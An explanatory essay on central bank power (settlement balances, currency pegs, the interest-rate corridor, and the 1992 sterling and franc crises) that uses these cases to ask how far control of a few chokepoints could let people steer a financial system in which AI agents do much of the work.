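# Central banks overpowered by markets, and what this says about human control of an AI-run financial system

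## What a central bank controls, and how it can lose control

On 16 September 1992 the Bank of England spent more than $22 billion in a few hours trying to keep sterling inside the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which tied member currencies to one another within bands, but the British government gave up the attempt that evening (Naef 2022, *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*). The Bank's legal powers did not change that day, but it could not hold the exchange rate the government had ordered.

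A central bank issues a country's currency and keeps the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another. The Bank of England does this for Britain, and the European Central Bank (ECB) does it for the countries that use the euro. Most central banks also set a short-term interest rate and lend to sound banks that run short of cash. Who chooses a central bank's goal varies. In 1992 British ministers decided what sterling should be worth and left the Bank of England to carry it out. Today the Bank aims for 2 per cent inflation, and a Bank committee sets the interest rate.

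### Money a central bank can create, and money it cannot

Suppose a customer of one British bank pays £1,000 to a customer of another. The first bank now owes the second £1,000, and the Bank of England settles the debt by moving £1,000 from the first bank's account at the Bank to the second's. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, described the deposits in these accounts as the ultimate means of settlement in his lecture *The importance of central bank reserves* (2024). Central bankers usually call them "reserves", but that word also means a country's holdings of foreign currency, so "settlement balances" is a safer name.

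The Bank is the "sole supplier" of this money (Manning, 2014, *The Bank of England as a bank*). It creates settlement balances when it lends to a commercial bank against collateral, or when it buys a government bond and credits the account of the seller's bank. Both are bookkeeping entries, so the Bank does not have to get the money from anyone first. The only limit is the effect that too much of it might have on interest rates and prices.

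The Bank uses the same accounts to influence interest rates. It sets a short-term interest rate, called the policy rate, and pays it on settlement balances. A commercial bank that can earn 4 per cent there overnight has little reason to lend to another bank at 3 per cent. Longer-term rates, such as those on mortgages and business loans, tend to follow the policy rate.

Foreign reserves are the foreign currency and gold that a country holds and can sell to support its own currency. Britain keeps its reserves in a Treasury account, the Exchange Equalisation Account, which the Bank of England manages day to day as the Treasury's agent. The reserves are finite because the Bank cannot create dollars or euros. A government can borrow foreign currency to add to its reserves, and Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, notes that Denmark's government can do this. But the government needs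 willing lenders and must repay them in a currency it cannot issue.

### How a peg works

A peg is a promise to hold a currency at, or within a band around, a fixed price in another currency. Denmark has run one since 1982, first against the German mark and then against the euro. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Learn about inflation, interest rates and the fixed exchange rate policy* gives a central rate of 746.038 kroner per 100 euro and a band of 2.25 per cent on either side, so 100 euro may cost between 729.252 and 762.824 kroner. If the krone strays, the bank first intervenes by buying or selling kroner to move the price. If that is not enough, it changes its interest rate. Raising the Danish rate relative to the euro area's makes kroner more attractive to hold, which pushes up their price.

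To support a weak krone, Danmarks Nationalbank buys kroner from a commercial bank and pays in foreign currency. This reduces both its foreign reserves and the commercial bank's settlement balance. Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Pegs Work* gives the example of a central bank that has issued 1,000 of domestic money, backed by 500 of domestic assets and 500 of foreign reserves. If the public decides to hold 10 per cent less of the currency and exchanges 100 of it for foreign reserves, the money supply falls by 10 per cent but the reserves fall by 20 per cent. A 50 per cent fall in demand for the money would exhaust the reserves.

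A central bank can resist upward pressure on its currency much more easily than downward pressure. When investors rushed into the krone in January and February 2015, Danmarks Nationalbank sold 275 billion kroner in exchange for foreign currency. It stated that it had an "unlimited supply of kroner" and that there was no limit to how high its foreign reserves could go, according to a market note on FXStreet (2015). A central bank can indeed keep creating its own currency to sell, though it risks losses if the foreign assets it accumulates fall in value. When it buys its own currency to stop it from falling, it has to use foreign reserves, which are limited.

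### The impossible trinity

Denmark uses its interest rate only to keep its exchange rate fixed, and it has little choice while money can move freely across its borders. A country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an interest rate of its own choosing all at once. Economists call this the impossible trinity, or the trilemma, and the University of Washington's *The Impossible Trinity* credits Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming with first explaining it clearly.

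Suppose the interest rate in the euro area is 2.5 per cent and Danmarks Nationalbank wants a rate of 0.5 per cent because Denmark is in a slump. A trader borrows 746 million kroner at the Danish rate, changes them into 100 million euros and lends those for a year. The trader is repaid 102.5 million euros, which buy about 765 million kroner at the pegged rate, and owes about 750 million kroner on the Danish loan. The profit is about 15 million kroner, with no risk as long as the peg holds. Every bank in Europe can make the same trade, and each one sells kroner to do it. To hold the peg, Danmarks Nationalbank has to buy those kroner with euros until it runs out or stops. It can stop by raising its rate to match the euro area's, which gives up the independent interest rate, or by letting the krone fall, which gives up the peg. Or the government can forbid the trade, which gives up free movement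 of capital.

*A tale of two trilemmas* gives a short general proof. Where capital is free to move, the domestic interest rate must equal the foreign rate plus the rate at which people expect the currency to lose value. If everyone believes a currency peg will hold, the expected loss is zero, so the two interest rates are the same. But if investors come to think there is an even chance of a 10 per cent devaluation within the month, they expect to lose 5 per cent in that month. They will want roughly that much extra interest to stay, or some 60 per cent a year, even if their doubts about the peg are mistaken.

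Denmark has accepted this trade-off to keep its peg to the euro. The ECB sets the overall level of Danish interest rates, as Danmarks Nationalbank's *Renewed global uncertainty and neutral monetary policy* explained in spring 2026, and Denmark sets only the gap between its rate and the ECB's. On 10 September 2026 Danmarks Nationalbank raised its policy rate by 0.25 percentage point to 2.10 per cent. Its *Interest rate increase* (2026) describes the move as "a consequence" of an equal rise by the ECB. In the spring the Danish rate was 0.40 percentage point below the euro area's; if that gap has not changed, the ECB's rate is now 2.50 per cent. In return, the peg has needed little intervention. At the end of February 2026, Danmarks Nationalbank had not intervened since December 2022.

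That small gap shows that the trinity is a matter of degree. The IMF's *Monetary Policy and Central Banking* (2023) says that countries with fixed exchange rates have "less scope" for a monetary policy of their own. Governments that try to go far beyond that scope have tended to regret it. UC Santa Cruz's *Impossible Trinity* summarises the work of the economist Joshua Aizenman, who traces the crises of Mexico in 1994, Asia in 1997 and Argentina in 2001 to attempts to have all three at once.

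### Chokepoint authority

A central bank influences the economy by changing the terms on accounts that the country's banks cannot do without. The rest of the economy adjusts, even though the central bank doesn't issue mortgages or run factories. This is an example of chokepoint authority, the power to steer a system by controlling one point that everything in it must pass through, without operating the rest.

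People now ask how far such authority stretches because AI systems may come to do much of an economy's work and make many of its decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this activity to be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. They also argue that institutions have served people partly because they depended on human labour. If that dependence goes, control of a few vital points may be much of what people have left.

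The claim that one point is enough rests on several conditions. The authority needs enough means, a bearable cost of using them, action in time, a correct idea of how the market will respond, and no way around the point. Turned into questions for any episode in which an authority lost, these become:

1. Did it run out of means?
2. Did it find the cost too high?
3. Did it act too late?
4. Did it misread the market?
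5. Did the market bypass it?

A central bank's loss of control is usually blamed on a lack of means, but currency turnover is a poor measure of the force against it, because turnover counts every trade, including the many that cancel one another out. Naef's account of 1992 compares the money Britain spent defending the pound with worldwide currency trading, which had reached $880 billion a day, thirty-nine times as much, and says the Bank of England "could not follow". Yet Denmark still has its peg, although daily turnover averaged $9.6 trillion by April 2025, according to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025*. A better measure is how much domestic money people could turn into foreign currency. *Financial Stability, the Trilemma, and International Reserves* (Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor, 2008) uses this, among other quantities, to explain how large a stock of reserves countries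 hold.

Rich countries probably seldom run out of reserves. Obstfeld and Rogoff argued in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) that these countries' monetary authorities "easily have the resources" to beat virtually any private attack, but the defence can do great damage to the wider economy once traders doubt that the authorities will go through with it. Some of the damage comes from the intervention itself, because each purchase of the home currency drains banks' settlement balances. If the central bank leaves them drained, overnight money grows scarce and interest rates rise; if it replaces them, it supplies the sellers with more currency to sell.

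When a government abandons a currency peg, it is hard to tell from outside whether it was unable to continue or unwilling to. The size of its remaining foreign reserves helps to distinguish the two. Rebelo and Vegh (2006), in *When Is It Optimal to Abandon a Fixed Exchange Rate?*, point to many episodes in which the central bank still had plenty of reserves when it abandoned the peg. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, argued that since governments can borrow reserves, we need to explain why they decide to keep or abandon a peg. Britain gave up its peg in large part because the governing party had courted mortgage holders and did not want to raise their payments.

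An authority that has both the means and the will to act can still fail if it acts too late. In the 1992 sterling crisis, the first rise in the policy rate came at 11:00 instead of the usual 9:45, after sterling had already traded below its ERM floor overnight. A measure that would sway traders who are still deciding whether to sell may do nothing once they have sold.

The fourth question is harder to answer from the record, because it concerns what officials believed. A rate rise works partly through how traders interpret it, and they may see it as a sign of resolve or of panic. Obstfeld describes a circle in which traders' expectations depend on what they think the government will do, and what the government does depends on how much harm those expectations have already caused. So the central bank has to predict what traders will do while they are trying to predict what it will do, and it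 can get this wrong even with every relevant statistic. The Bank of England's dealers were still reporting better sentiment less than two weeks before the collapse.

There are ways around the central bank's control even in ordinary times. Bailey notes that a payment between two customers of the same commercial bank need not involve the central bank. Bankers who trust each other can also let debts build up and settle only the difference, as London's goldsmiths did with one another's notes before the Bank of England existed. British banks still depend on the Bank, because people value a deposit largely for being able to move it elsewhere at full value, which requires settlement balances. The sterling policy rate has much less effect on a company that borrows, sets its prices and pays its suppliers in dollars.

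An authority may fail in several ways in the same week, and one failure can cause another. For example, delay lets doubt spread, which makes the defence more expensive.

### Stopping and steering

The power to stop a bank's activity (a veto) is different from the power to direct it (steering), but the two are easy to confuse because a central bank often has both. A central bank that runs the settlement accounts can in principle refuse a bank access to them, which would make it very hard for that bank to keep paying others. But the refusal would not make the bank lend to house-builders instead of currency traders, or lend at a lower rate. To steer the bank's lending, the central bank needs it to stay in business and respond predictably to incentives.

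A veto gives some power to steer. Someone who can keep rejecting proposals will sometimes get a good one, and the threat of rejection may improve what people propose. But the person with the veto can choose only from what others put forward, and has to be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one. The threat also becomes less credible the more harm it would do to carry it out. If cutting off a large bank would bring down its creditors, everyone involved, including the bank, knows that the authority will hesitate.

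A government whose currency is under attack can impose capital controls, which forbid people to move money out of the country. If it can enforce them, the selling stops, but the controls do not convince anyone that the currency is worth its official price.

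## How a small central bank sets the interest rate of a large market

In the late 1990s, American banks and other institutions kept less than $50 billion in their accounts at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, while the market in dollar bonds and similar debt was worth nearly $14 trillion. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman found this disparity puzzling in *The Future of Monetary Policy* (1999). The Fed bought $1 billion of securities in a year under a tight policy and $5 billion under a loose one, and a single private firm could trade more than $1 billion in one transaction. Yet interest rates across the market moved when the Fed changed its policy, which makes this the strongest case for chokepoint authority.

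### Why banks settle in central bank money

Suppose a British bank starts the day with an empty account at the Bank of England. By evening its customers have paid £300 million to customers of other banks and received £200 million, so it has to find £100 million. It can borrow from a bank with money to spare, or sell a bond to another bank. Either way, existing money only moves between banks' accounts at the Bank of England. If banks as a group are short, one of them has to go to the central bank and accept its terms, which is why Friedman calls the central bank a monopolist.

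Banks could settle with one another without the central bank, and to some extent they do. CHIPS, a private American network, cancels out its members' payments to one another during the day, but when Friedman wrote, the sums left over each evening still went through the Fed. Michael Woodford (2000), in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money*, gives two reasons why banks would keep using the central bank even if no law required it. First, nobody doubts its ability to pay in its own currency. Second, the government keeps an account there, so banks need to settle at least their customers' dealings with the government there.

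Charles Goodhart (2000), in *Can Central Banking Survive the IT Revolution?*, puts more weight on politics. He argues that technology has never prevented banks from settling directly with each other, and that central banks exist largely because governments wanted them and wrote the law to suit them. If he is right, central banks will keep their monopoly as long as governments want them to.

### The corridor

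A central bank can use this position to fix the overnight rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another until the next morning. Suppose it pays 4 per cent on deposits and lends at 4.25 per cent against collateral. A bank with £100 million to spare can earn £10,959 by leaving the money at the central bank overnight, so it will not lend to another bank for less. A bank that is £100 million short can borrow from the central bank for £11,644, so it will not pay another bank more. If the two banks deal with each other at a rate in between, they share the £685 difference, and both do better than they would by dealing with the central bank.

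The limits are the same whether banks trade £1 billion or £100 billion that night, because the central bank offers both rates for any amount. To raise the market rate by half a point, it announces that it will now pay 4.5 per cent and charge 4.75 per cent.

Where the market rate settles inside the corridor depends on how worried banks are about running short. Woodford explains this with a model by Graeme Guthrie and Julian Wright. In the afternoon a bank's treasurer can borrow an extra pound from another bank at a rate *r*, without yet knowing how the day will end. With probability *p* the bank will end the day short, and the extra pound will save it from borrowing at 4.25 per cent. Otherwise the pound will earn 4 per cent at the central bank. Treasurers keep borrowing until the cost of the pound equals its expected value:

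*r* = 4.25*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*r* − 4) / (4.25 − 4)

If a bank is as likely to end the day short as in surplus, *r* is 4.125 per cent, the middle of the corridor. The second form of the equation shows that a bank's choice depends only on where the market rate lies between the two official rates. If the central bank raises both official rates by the same amount, banks want to hold the same settlement balances as before, so it can raise interest rates without making those balances scarcer. If it supplies such large balances that no bank expects to run short, *p* falls to zero and the market rate falls to the deposit rate.

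In March 1999 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand adopted a corridor, lending to banks at a quarter of a percentage point above its target rate and paying a quarter of a point below it on their deposits. Over roughly the next year, according to Woodford, the overnight rate matched the target to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point on all but 11 days. The Reserve Bank raised its target five times, and each time the market rate moved to the new level immediately. It did this while aiming to leave the country's banks with a combined total of only about NZ$20 million overnight.

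The match was so close partly because the banks had an unwritten convention of lending to one another at exactly the target rate. The convention failed in May 1999 and again in February 2000, when large government payments left the system short of cash and the banks that still had cash held out for a higher rate. Many of the banks that were short borrowed from the Reserve Bank instead.

Market rates can move outside the corridor. The floor protects only lenders that have an account at the central bank, so a fund without one may accept a lower rate. The ceiling works only if banks are willing to borrow from the central bank. In the United States in 2000 they were reluctant to, and the market rate could rise above the Fed's lending rate. The Fed also paid no interest on settlement balances then, so the floor was zero. Hall and Reis (2016) report in *Achieving Price Stability by Manipulating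 the Central Bank's Payment on Reserves* that all major central banks now pay or charge interest on these balances.

### From one night to many years

Households and companies seldom borrow overnight, but the overnight rate matters to them because lenders can choose between one long loan and a series of short ones. An investor lending for two years can buy a two-year bond, or buy a one-year bond now and another next year. If one-year bonds pay 4 per cent today and investors expect them to pay 5 per cent next year, a two-year bond has to pay about 4.5 per cent a year, leaving aside any extra for risk. If the central bank persuades investors that next year's rate will be 3 per cent, the two-year rate falls to about 3.5 per cent, even though today's one-year rate is unchanged.

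The same reasoning links the overnight rate to ten-year and thirty-year rates, with more guesswork at each step. When long-term rates rise, it costs more to finance a house or a factory, so people build fewer of them. The currency also tends to rise, which makes exports more expensive. The central bank controls the overnight rate precisely, but the rest depends on what traders think it will do later. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes the central bank as "recruiting" the market to change the economy on its behalf. He expects this to become harder if the traders are AI systems that have learned how the bank behaves.

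Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared a central bank's influence over market interest rates to a goal that Diego Maradona scored against England in the 1986 World Cup. Maradona was able to run 60 yards past five defenders in an almost straight line because they expected him to turn left or right and moved accordingly. In his lecture *Monetary Policy: Practice Ahead of Theory* (2005), King said that the Bank had done something similar in 2002. It left its policy rate unchanged while traders went from expecting a swift recovery to fearing a long slowdown. Their forecasts of future policy rates moved with the outlook, which affected spending and inflation, so the Bank had less need to change its rate.

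King added that Maradona could not score this way in every game. If the Bank never changed its rate, traders would stop expecting it to, and their expectations would no longer move market rates for it. As long as a central bank does sometimes change its rate, better-informed traders could help it. Woodford argued in a later paper that they would make monetary policy more effective, because the central bank could use signals about future policy as a separate tool and market rates would follow its own rate more closely.

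### An army with only a signal corps?

Friedman feared that central banks might keep sending signals after losing the power behind them, like an army with only a signal corps, the unit that carries messages. He illustrated this with a scene from the film *Genghis Khan* in which a Chinese emperor writes an elegant poem to express his displeasure with the Mongols, confident that this will make them stop. Later in the film, the emperor lies in the mud after the Mongols have attacked his capital.

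Friedman saw three developments that could bring this about. The first was private money. New York's transit authority had tried, without much success, to get shops to accept its fare cards. If shops accepted such cards and then spent the balances instead of cashing them in, people could buy things without bank money, and banks would need no settlement balances for those purchases. The second was lending outside the banks. Commercial banks' share of the assets of American financial intermediaries fell from 51 per cent in 1950 to 24 per cent by 1999. The third was that a network like CHIPS might start settling its final sums on the books of a private bank.

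King had gone further in *Challenges for Monetary Policy* (1999). He imagined computers that would settle each purchase instantly by selling some of the buyer's financial assets and buying others for the seller, following rules both had agreed in advance. Nobody would need settlement balances, and central banks in their present form would disappear. The system would need far more computing power than existed at the time, but King saw no obstacle in principle. Charles Freedman of the Bank of Canada, in *Monetary Policy Implementation* (2000), thought it extremely unlikely that electronic money would displace central banks' settlement services in the foreseeable future.

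Goodhart argued that a central bank could set interest rates even in King's world. It could raise them by offering to borrow at a higher rate than anyone else, or lower them by offering to lend at a lower one. A private firm that did this might ruin itself, but a central bank can bear the losses because the government stands behind it. Traders know this, so an announcement, which Goodhart calls an "open mouth operation", is usually enough. The economist Kevin Dowd objected that governments would refuse to cover the losses. Goodhart answered that governments could then change the law to force people to use the central bank. He thought a central bank's power ultimately comes from the state and would last as long as the state wanted it to.

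Woodford thought the central bank would not need to trade on a large scale or take large losses. A government that wants to fix the price of oil needs a stock of oil, just as a government that defends a currency peg needs foreign reserves. But a pound on deposit at the Bank of England is worth a pound by definition, because contracts in pounds promise to deliver either these deposits or something that people accept as equivalent. The Bank can therefore choose both how many of these pounds exist and how much interest they earn, whereas a private borrower can choose only one of the two and the market decides the other.

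If settlement balances became no more useful than any other safe overnight investment, the Bank could issue a fixed amount of them and pay 4 per cent interest. Banks would not lend elsewhere for less than 4 per cent. If the market paid more, they would all try to get rid of their balances, which as a group they cannot do, so the market rate would have to be 4 per cent. On Woodford's account, a central bank would keep control of interest rates in its own currency, though fewer people might use that currency.

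Replying in *Decoupling at the Margin* (2000), Friedman accepted that a corridor can fix an interest rate, but he suspected that New Zealand's small trades were enough only because traders believed the Reserve Bank could make very large ones if it had to. He also did not think that Woodford's point about the meaning of a pound or a dollar was a full explanation. Expectations of inflation hardly change over a single night, so a central bank that moves the overnight rate also moves the real rate (the rate after inflation). Defining the currency does not by itself explain how small trades can do that.

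Friedman worried more that a central bank might keep perfect control of a rate that no longer mattered, which he called "decoupling". Suppose the US government had repaid almost all its debt and only $100,000 of its long-term bonds remained. The Fed could easily push their yield to zero, but this would make no difference to anyone taking out a mortgage. He thought requiring people to pay their taxes out of ordinary bank deposits might do a good deal to prevent decoupling, although a year earlier he had doubted that such a rule would be enough.

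Central banks have since moved towards Woodford's method of steering market rates through the interest they pay, but an earlier episode in New Zealand supports Friedman's point about the power behind the signals. In the last two weeks of 1992, market rates did not rise, although the Reserve Bank had suggested they should. On 7 January 1993 the Bank cut its target for the banks' settlement cash from NZ$20 million to zero, and the overnight rate immediately rose by 5 percentage points. Such a small sum could have this effect only because banks needed it to settle their payments.

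If nobody needed settlement balances, the central bank would have to rely on the interest it pays on balances to set rates. It could always create the money to pay this interest. But on balances of £500 billion, each extra percentage point would cost £5 billion a year, and the government would have to accept the loss. Goodhart and Dowd disagreed about whether the government would have the political will to do so.

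### Leaving the currency

The simplest way to escape a central bank is to use another country's currency. Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000, and El Salvador followed in 2001. The Fed now sets the basic interest rate for both countries without having to consider conditions in either. If a local bank runs short of dollars, its country's central bank can lend it only those it already has or can borrow, because only the Fed can create more.

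A country can also partly adopt a foreign currency without any official decision. If 60 per cent of its loans are in dollars, a rise in the local policy rate directly affects only the other 40 per cent. Friedman expected that, as more people used foreign currencies, each central bank would influence scattered parts of many economies instead of the whole of one. Goodhart thought that electronic money would make it easier to move funds abroad and so harder to defend a peg, which would push governments to either float their currency or give it up.

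Stablecoins, private digital tokens that promise to keep a fixed value in an ordinary currency, have made it easier to hold dollars outside the United States. A customer pays the issuer $100 from a bank account, and the issuer creates 100 tokens and invests the $100, largely in short-term US government debt. The tokens can then pass from one person to another on a shared electronic ledger without changing any bank's settlement balance. Banks are involved again only when someone redeems the tokens for ordinary dollars. Friedman imagined something similar for New York's fare cards, on a much smaller scale. By late 2025, about $300 billion of stablecoins were in circulation, almost all tied to the dollar.

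The GENIUS Act, the main US stablecoin law, passed in July 2025 and will take effect by January 2027. It requires issuers to back their tokens one for one with safe dollar assets and forbids them to pay interest to holders. The European Union's rules, which have applied to stablecoins since June 2024, also forbid interest. Holders therefore earn no extra interest when the Fed raises its rate, which gives them a reason to move their money into assets that pay interest.

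Dollar stablecoins take some payments away from American banks, but the Fed keeps most of its influence because their users still set prices and make contracts in dollars. Other central banks have more to lose. Someone in a country with high inflation can now hold dollars on a phone without a dollar bank account, and the local central bank's interest rate has little effect on that money.

### Payments by AI agents

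AI agents, which are AI systems with delegated authority to take actions such as trades or payments, could make any of these routes more common. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still made the purchases. Technology companies and payment firms are working to automate the purchases too. Breeden said that regulators and the industry still have to settle how a user gives an agent permission to spend, who is liable when it makes a mistake, and how to stop companies from building incompatible systems.

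The companies building these systems have not settled on one kind of money. In 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service in stablecoins. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, also covers bank cards and bank transfers.

If an agent pays by card or bank transfer, banks still settle the payment in central bank money. If it pays in a dollar stablecoin, it can avoid the banks, but the price is still in dollars and the Fed's rate still affects the choice between spending and saving. An agent could also pay by handing over a small part of a portfolio of assets, as King described in 1999. Even then, by Woodford's argument, a central bank would keep its influence for as long as people and their agents made contracts in its currency. People tend to stay with one currency because thinking in several is a nuisance, but a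 program can convert between them with almost no effort.

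## Sterling and the French franc in September 1992

A central bank can offer to borrow or lend any amount to steer interest rates, because it creates the money it pays with. In September 1992, however, the rules of the ERM obliged the Bank of England to buy every pound offered at DM2.7780, the bottom of sterling's band, and to pay in foreign currency, which it could not create.

Britain had joined the ERM in October 1990 at a central rate of DM2.95, when its inflation was 10.9 per cent. In *Black Wednesday* (2005), Alan Budd, the Treasury's chief economic adviser from 1991 to 1997, calls the decision "in a sense" an admission of failure. Governments had spent years looking for a domestic policy to control inflation, and now hoped to import Germany's lower inflation by tying the pound to the mark.

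In exchange, Britain had to keep its interest rates close to Germany's. The German central bank, the Bundesbank, was keeping its rates high to contain inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession. British output fell by 1.4 per cent in 1991, and unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million during two years of membership. Ministers did not match a German rate rise in December 1991, and in May 1992 they cut the British rate to 10 per cent. Budd thinks these decisions eventually made the peg less credible.

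### A calm that ended overnight

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single European currency. Traders could no longer assume that governments would hold exchange rates steady until the new currency arrived, and a French referendum on 20 September could end the treaty. The Italian lira came under pressure first. On 8 September the Bank of England's dealers wrote that sterling was "uncomfortable but not under great pressure", and two days later they still saw buyers as well as sellers. They did not report that traders saw the pound as the next candidate for devaluation until Monday 14 September, after Italy had in effect devalued by 7 per cent.

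Naef checks the dealers' impression against an index of exchange market pressure. A central bank under attack can let its currency fall, raise its interest rate or sell reserves, so the exchange rate alone would miss much of an attack. The index adds up three daily figures for each country: the change in its exchange rate (*e*), the gap between its interest rate and Germany's (*r*), and its intervention (*int*). Naef subtracts each figure's average, μ, and divides by its standard deviation, σ, which puts all three on the same scale:

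EMP = (Δ*e* − μ<sub>e</sub>)/σ<sub>e</sub> + (Δ*r* − μ<sub>r</sub>)/σ<sub>r</sub> + (*int* − μ<sub>int</sub>)/σ<sub>int</sub>

Here, each term in the index is positive when it indicates pressure on the currency. Sterling's index was 1.5 on the Monday, in line with the previous twenty days, and 2.5 on the Tuesday, still lower than on 25 August. On the Wednesday it reached the highest level for any of twelve European countries in some 3,200 trading days between 1986 and 1995, 35 standard deviations above an average day's reading.

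The index registers selling only once it has moved a price, an interest rate or the reserves, so it misses a trader who has arranged to borrow pounds but has not yet sold them. OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today's central bankers* (2022) reports that the Treasury borrowed 10 billion ecus (the European Community's currency unit) to defend sterling without realising that the hedge fund manager George Soros was gathering $10 billion to bet against the pound.

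The Bank's own buying of sterling may also have contributed to the calm. Government papers described in The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost Black Wednesday* show that the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September. If it sold $22 billion of that on one day, it sold some $17 billion on the others, which suggests that sterling was under real pressure on those days too.

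The trigger was probably a remark by Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president. He was already on bad terms with Norman Lamont, the British chancellor of the exchequer. At a meeting in Bath on 4 and 5 September, Lamont pressed him hard to cut German rates. Schlesinger said only that he saw no immediate need to raise them, which Lamont then presented to reporters as a firm promise. When the Bundesbank made a small cut on 14 September, the *Financial Times* wrote that it had bowed to external pressure.

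The next evening, after the London market closed, Schlesinger told two newspapers that a wider realignment of currencies would have worked better than Italy's devaluation alone, and that more pressure on exchange rates was possible. By 8 pm a summary was on the news wires. The Bank of England contacted the Bundesbank, which replied that the story was "unauthorised". Before London opened on Wednesday, sterling had traded below its ERM floor.

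### Black Wednesday

The Bank usually intervened in secret, but that morning it bought pounds openly to show its resolve. It bought £325 million between 8:00 and 8:30, and more than £1 billion by 9:00. The German and French central banks bought another £150 million with the Bank's money, without telling the press whose money it was. At 11:00 the government raised the policy rate from 10 to 12 per cent, and at 14:15 it announced a further rise to 15 per cent, to take effect the next day. The first rise failed to stem the selling, and the second slowed it but left sterling at its floor.

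Such large rises did so little because the possible profit from a devaluation was far greater than the cost of borrowing pounds overnight. Suppose a trader borrowed £100 million and sold it to the Bank for DM277.8 million. If the pound then fell to DM2.50, the trader could buy the £100 million back for DM250 million and keep DM27.8 million, or about £11 million. Borrowing the pounds for one night cost about £27,000 at 10 per cent a year and £41,000 at 15 per cent. Even at 500 per cent, the rate that Sweden's central bank set that same day, the cost would have been only about £1.4 million. If the peg held, the trader could buy the pounds back near the sale price and lose little. A rate rise therefore has little effect on traders who expect a peg to break by the evening, though it can deter those who think it will probably last the month.

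The Bank had to keep buying sterling while Britain stayed in the ERM, and leaving took most of the day. The Bank advised the government to leave. John Major, the prime minister, kept to his planned appointments to give an impression of normality while European governments discussed what to do. Britain wanted to suspend the whole mechanism for a time, but the French government needed it intact for the referendum four days later. The Bundesbank insisted that central banks follow the rule and keep buying. At 16:00 the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving, and at 19:30 Lamont told the public. Treasury papers released in 2005 suggest that ministers would have done better to withdraw at once, according to The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*.

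### What Britain spent and what it lost

The Bank received pounds in exchange for the $22 billion, so it lost only the amount by which those pounds later fell in value. If it sold $1.8 billion for £1 billion and later bought the dollars back at $1.50 to the pound, they would cost £1.2 billion, and the Bank would have lost £200 million.

The Treasury applied the same idea to the whole episode, comparing what the reserves were actually worth at later dates with what they would have been worth if the Bank had not intervened on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* gives the resulting "best estimate" of the cost as $4.9 billion, or £3.3 billion. Because this includes intervention before Black Wednesday, it is best compared with the nearly $40 billion that the Bank sold in August and September. It is about an eighth of that amount.

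Estimates of the UK's loss depend on the dates used. The UK Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put it at £3.3 billion as of February 1994, on what it called the most sensible assumptions. Another internal Treasury paper, *The cost of intervention* (2005), arrived at $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the losses in March 1993, the government answered that they "cannot be calculated unambiguously" (Hansard, 1993). The £4 billion total in The Independent's headline includes a further £800 million that the government lost from the reserves between April and September 1992. Earlier published guesses had gone as high as £27 billion.

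### Had the market become too big?

Naef concludes that the Bank could still overpower the currency market in 1952, but that the market had outgrown it by 1992. This conclusion rests on daily turnover of $880 billion, a figure that counts the same money many times. Suppose a pension fund sells £100 million to a bank, and the pounds pass through two more banks before reaching an importer who needs them. The four sales add £400 million to turnover, but the central bank has not had to buy any pounds, because the importer wanted them.

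The foreign exchange market turned over $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025. BIS classes 42 per cent of that as foreign exchange swaps, in which two parties typically exchange currencies now and agree to reverse the exchange later, often within a week. Ordinary spot purchases made up 31 per cent. Trading between dealers accounted for 46 per cent of the total, and about $1.2 trillion was trades banks made to move risk between their own desks or to tidy up their books. Sterling was on one side of 10.2 per cent of all trades, or roughly $980 billion a day, and no central bank had to absorb any of it.

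When the pound was at the floor of its peg, the Bank of England had to buy only the pounds that nobody else wanted at that price. On 16 September 1992 these came to about $22 billion, which is therefore the best available measure of the selling pressure on the Bank. That pressure could have grown much larger, because anyone who owned pounds or could borrow them was free to sell. Treasury officials had worried about this in 1985. Foreigners' sterling holdings in London had risen from $6.2 billion in 1973 to $42.4 billion in early 1985, according to a paper described in OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023). In this sense, Naef is right that the market had outgrown the reserves.

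The ratio of Britain's reserves to daily world currency trading does not show whether Britain could hold a peg today. Before the crisis, Britain had net reserves of $18 billion, about 2 per cent of a day's trading. OMFIF put Britain's total reserves at between $180 billion and $200 billion in 2022, which is also about 2 per cent of daily trading in 2025. The later figure is gross, so the two are not exactly comparable. A better test came in the week after Black Wednesday, when traders in the same market bet against the French franc and lost.

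### The defence of the franc

French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty on 20 September, but the selling of francs continued and became intense on 22 and 23 September. As the markets opened on the 23rd, the French and German central banks and finance ministries jointly declared that they had no intention of devaluing the franc. The Banque de France bought huge amounts of francs and raised a key interest rate from 10.5 to 13 per cent, The Independent reported at the time. Jacques de Larosière, the bank's governor, later told the other European governors that the overnight interest rate had passed 30 per cent in one session and stayed above 20 per cent for several days (Committee of Governors, *Procès-verbal de la 270ème séance du Comité des gouverneurs*, 1992).

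According to Naef, the Banque de France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, 50% more than Britain, and bought almost exactly the same amount back over the next 23 trading days. But the same chapter also puts the intervention at 71.7 billion francs, which does not match the dollar figure. Naef converts the French profit of 1.1 billion francs into $214.7 million, which implies a rate of about 5.1 francs to the dollar. At that rate, 71.7 billion francs is only about $14 billion.

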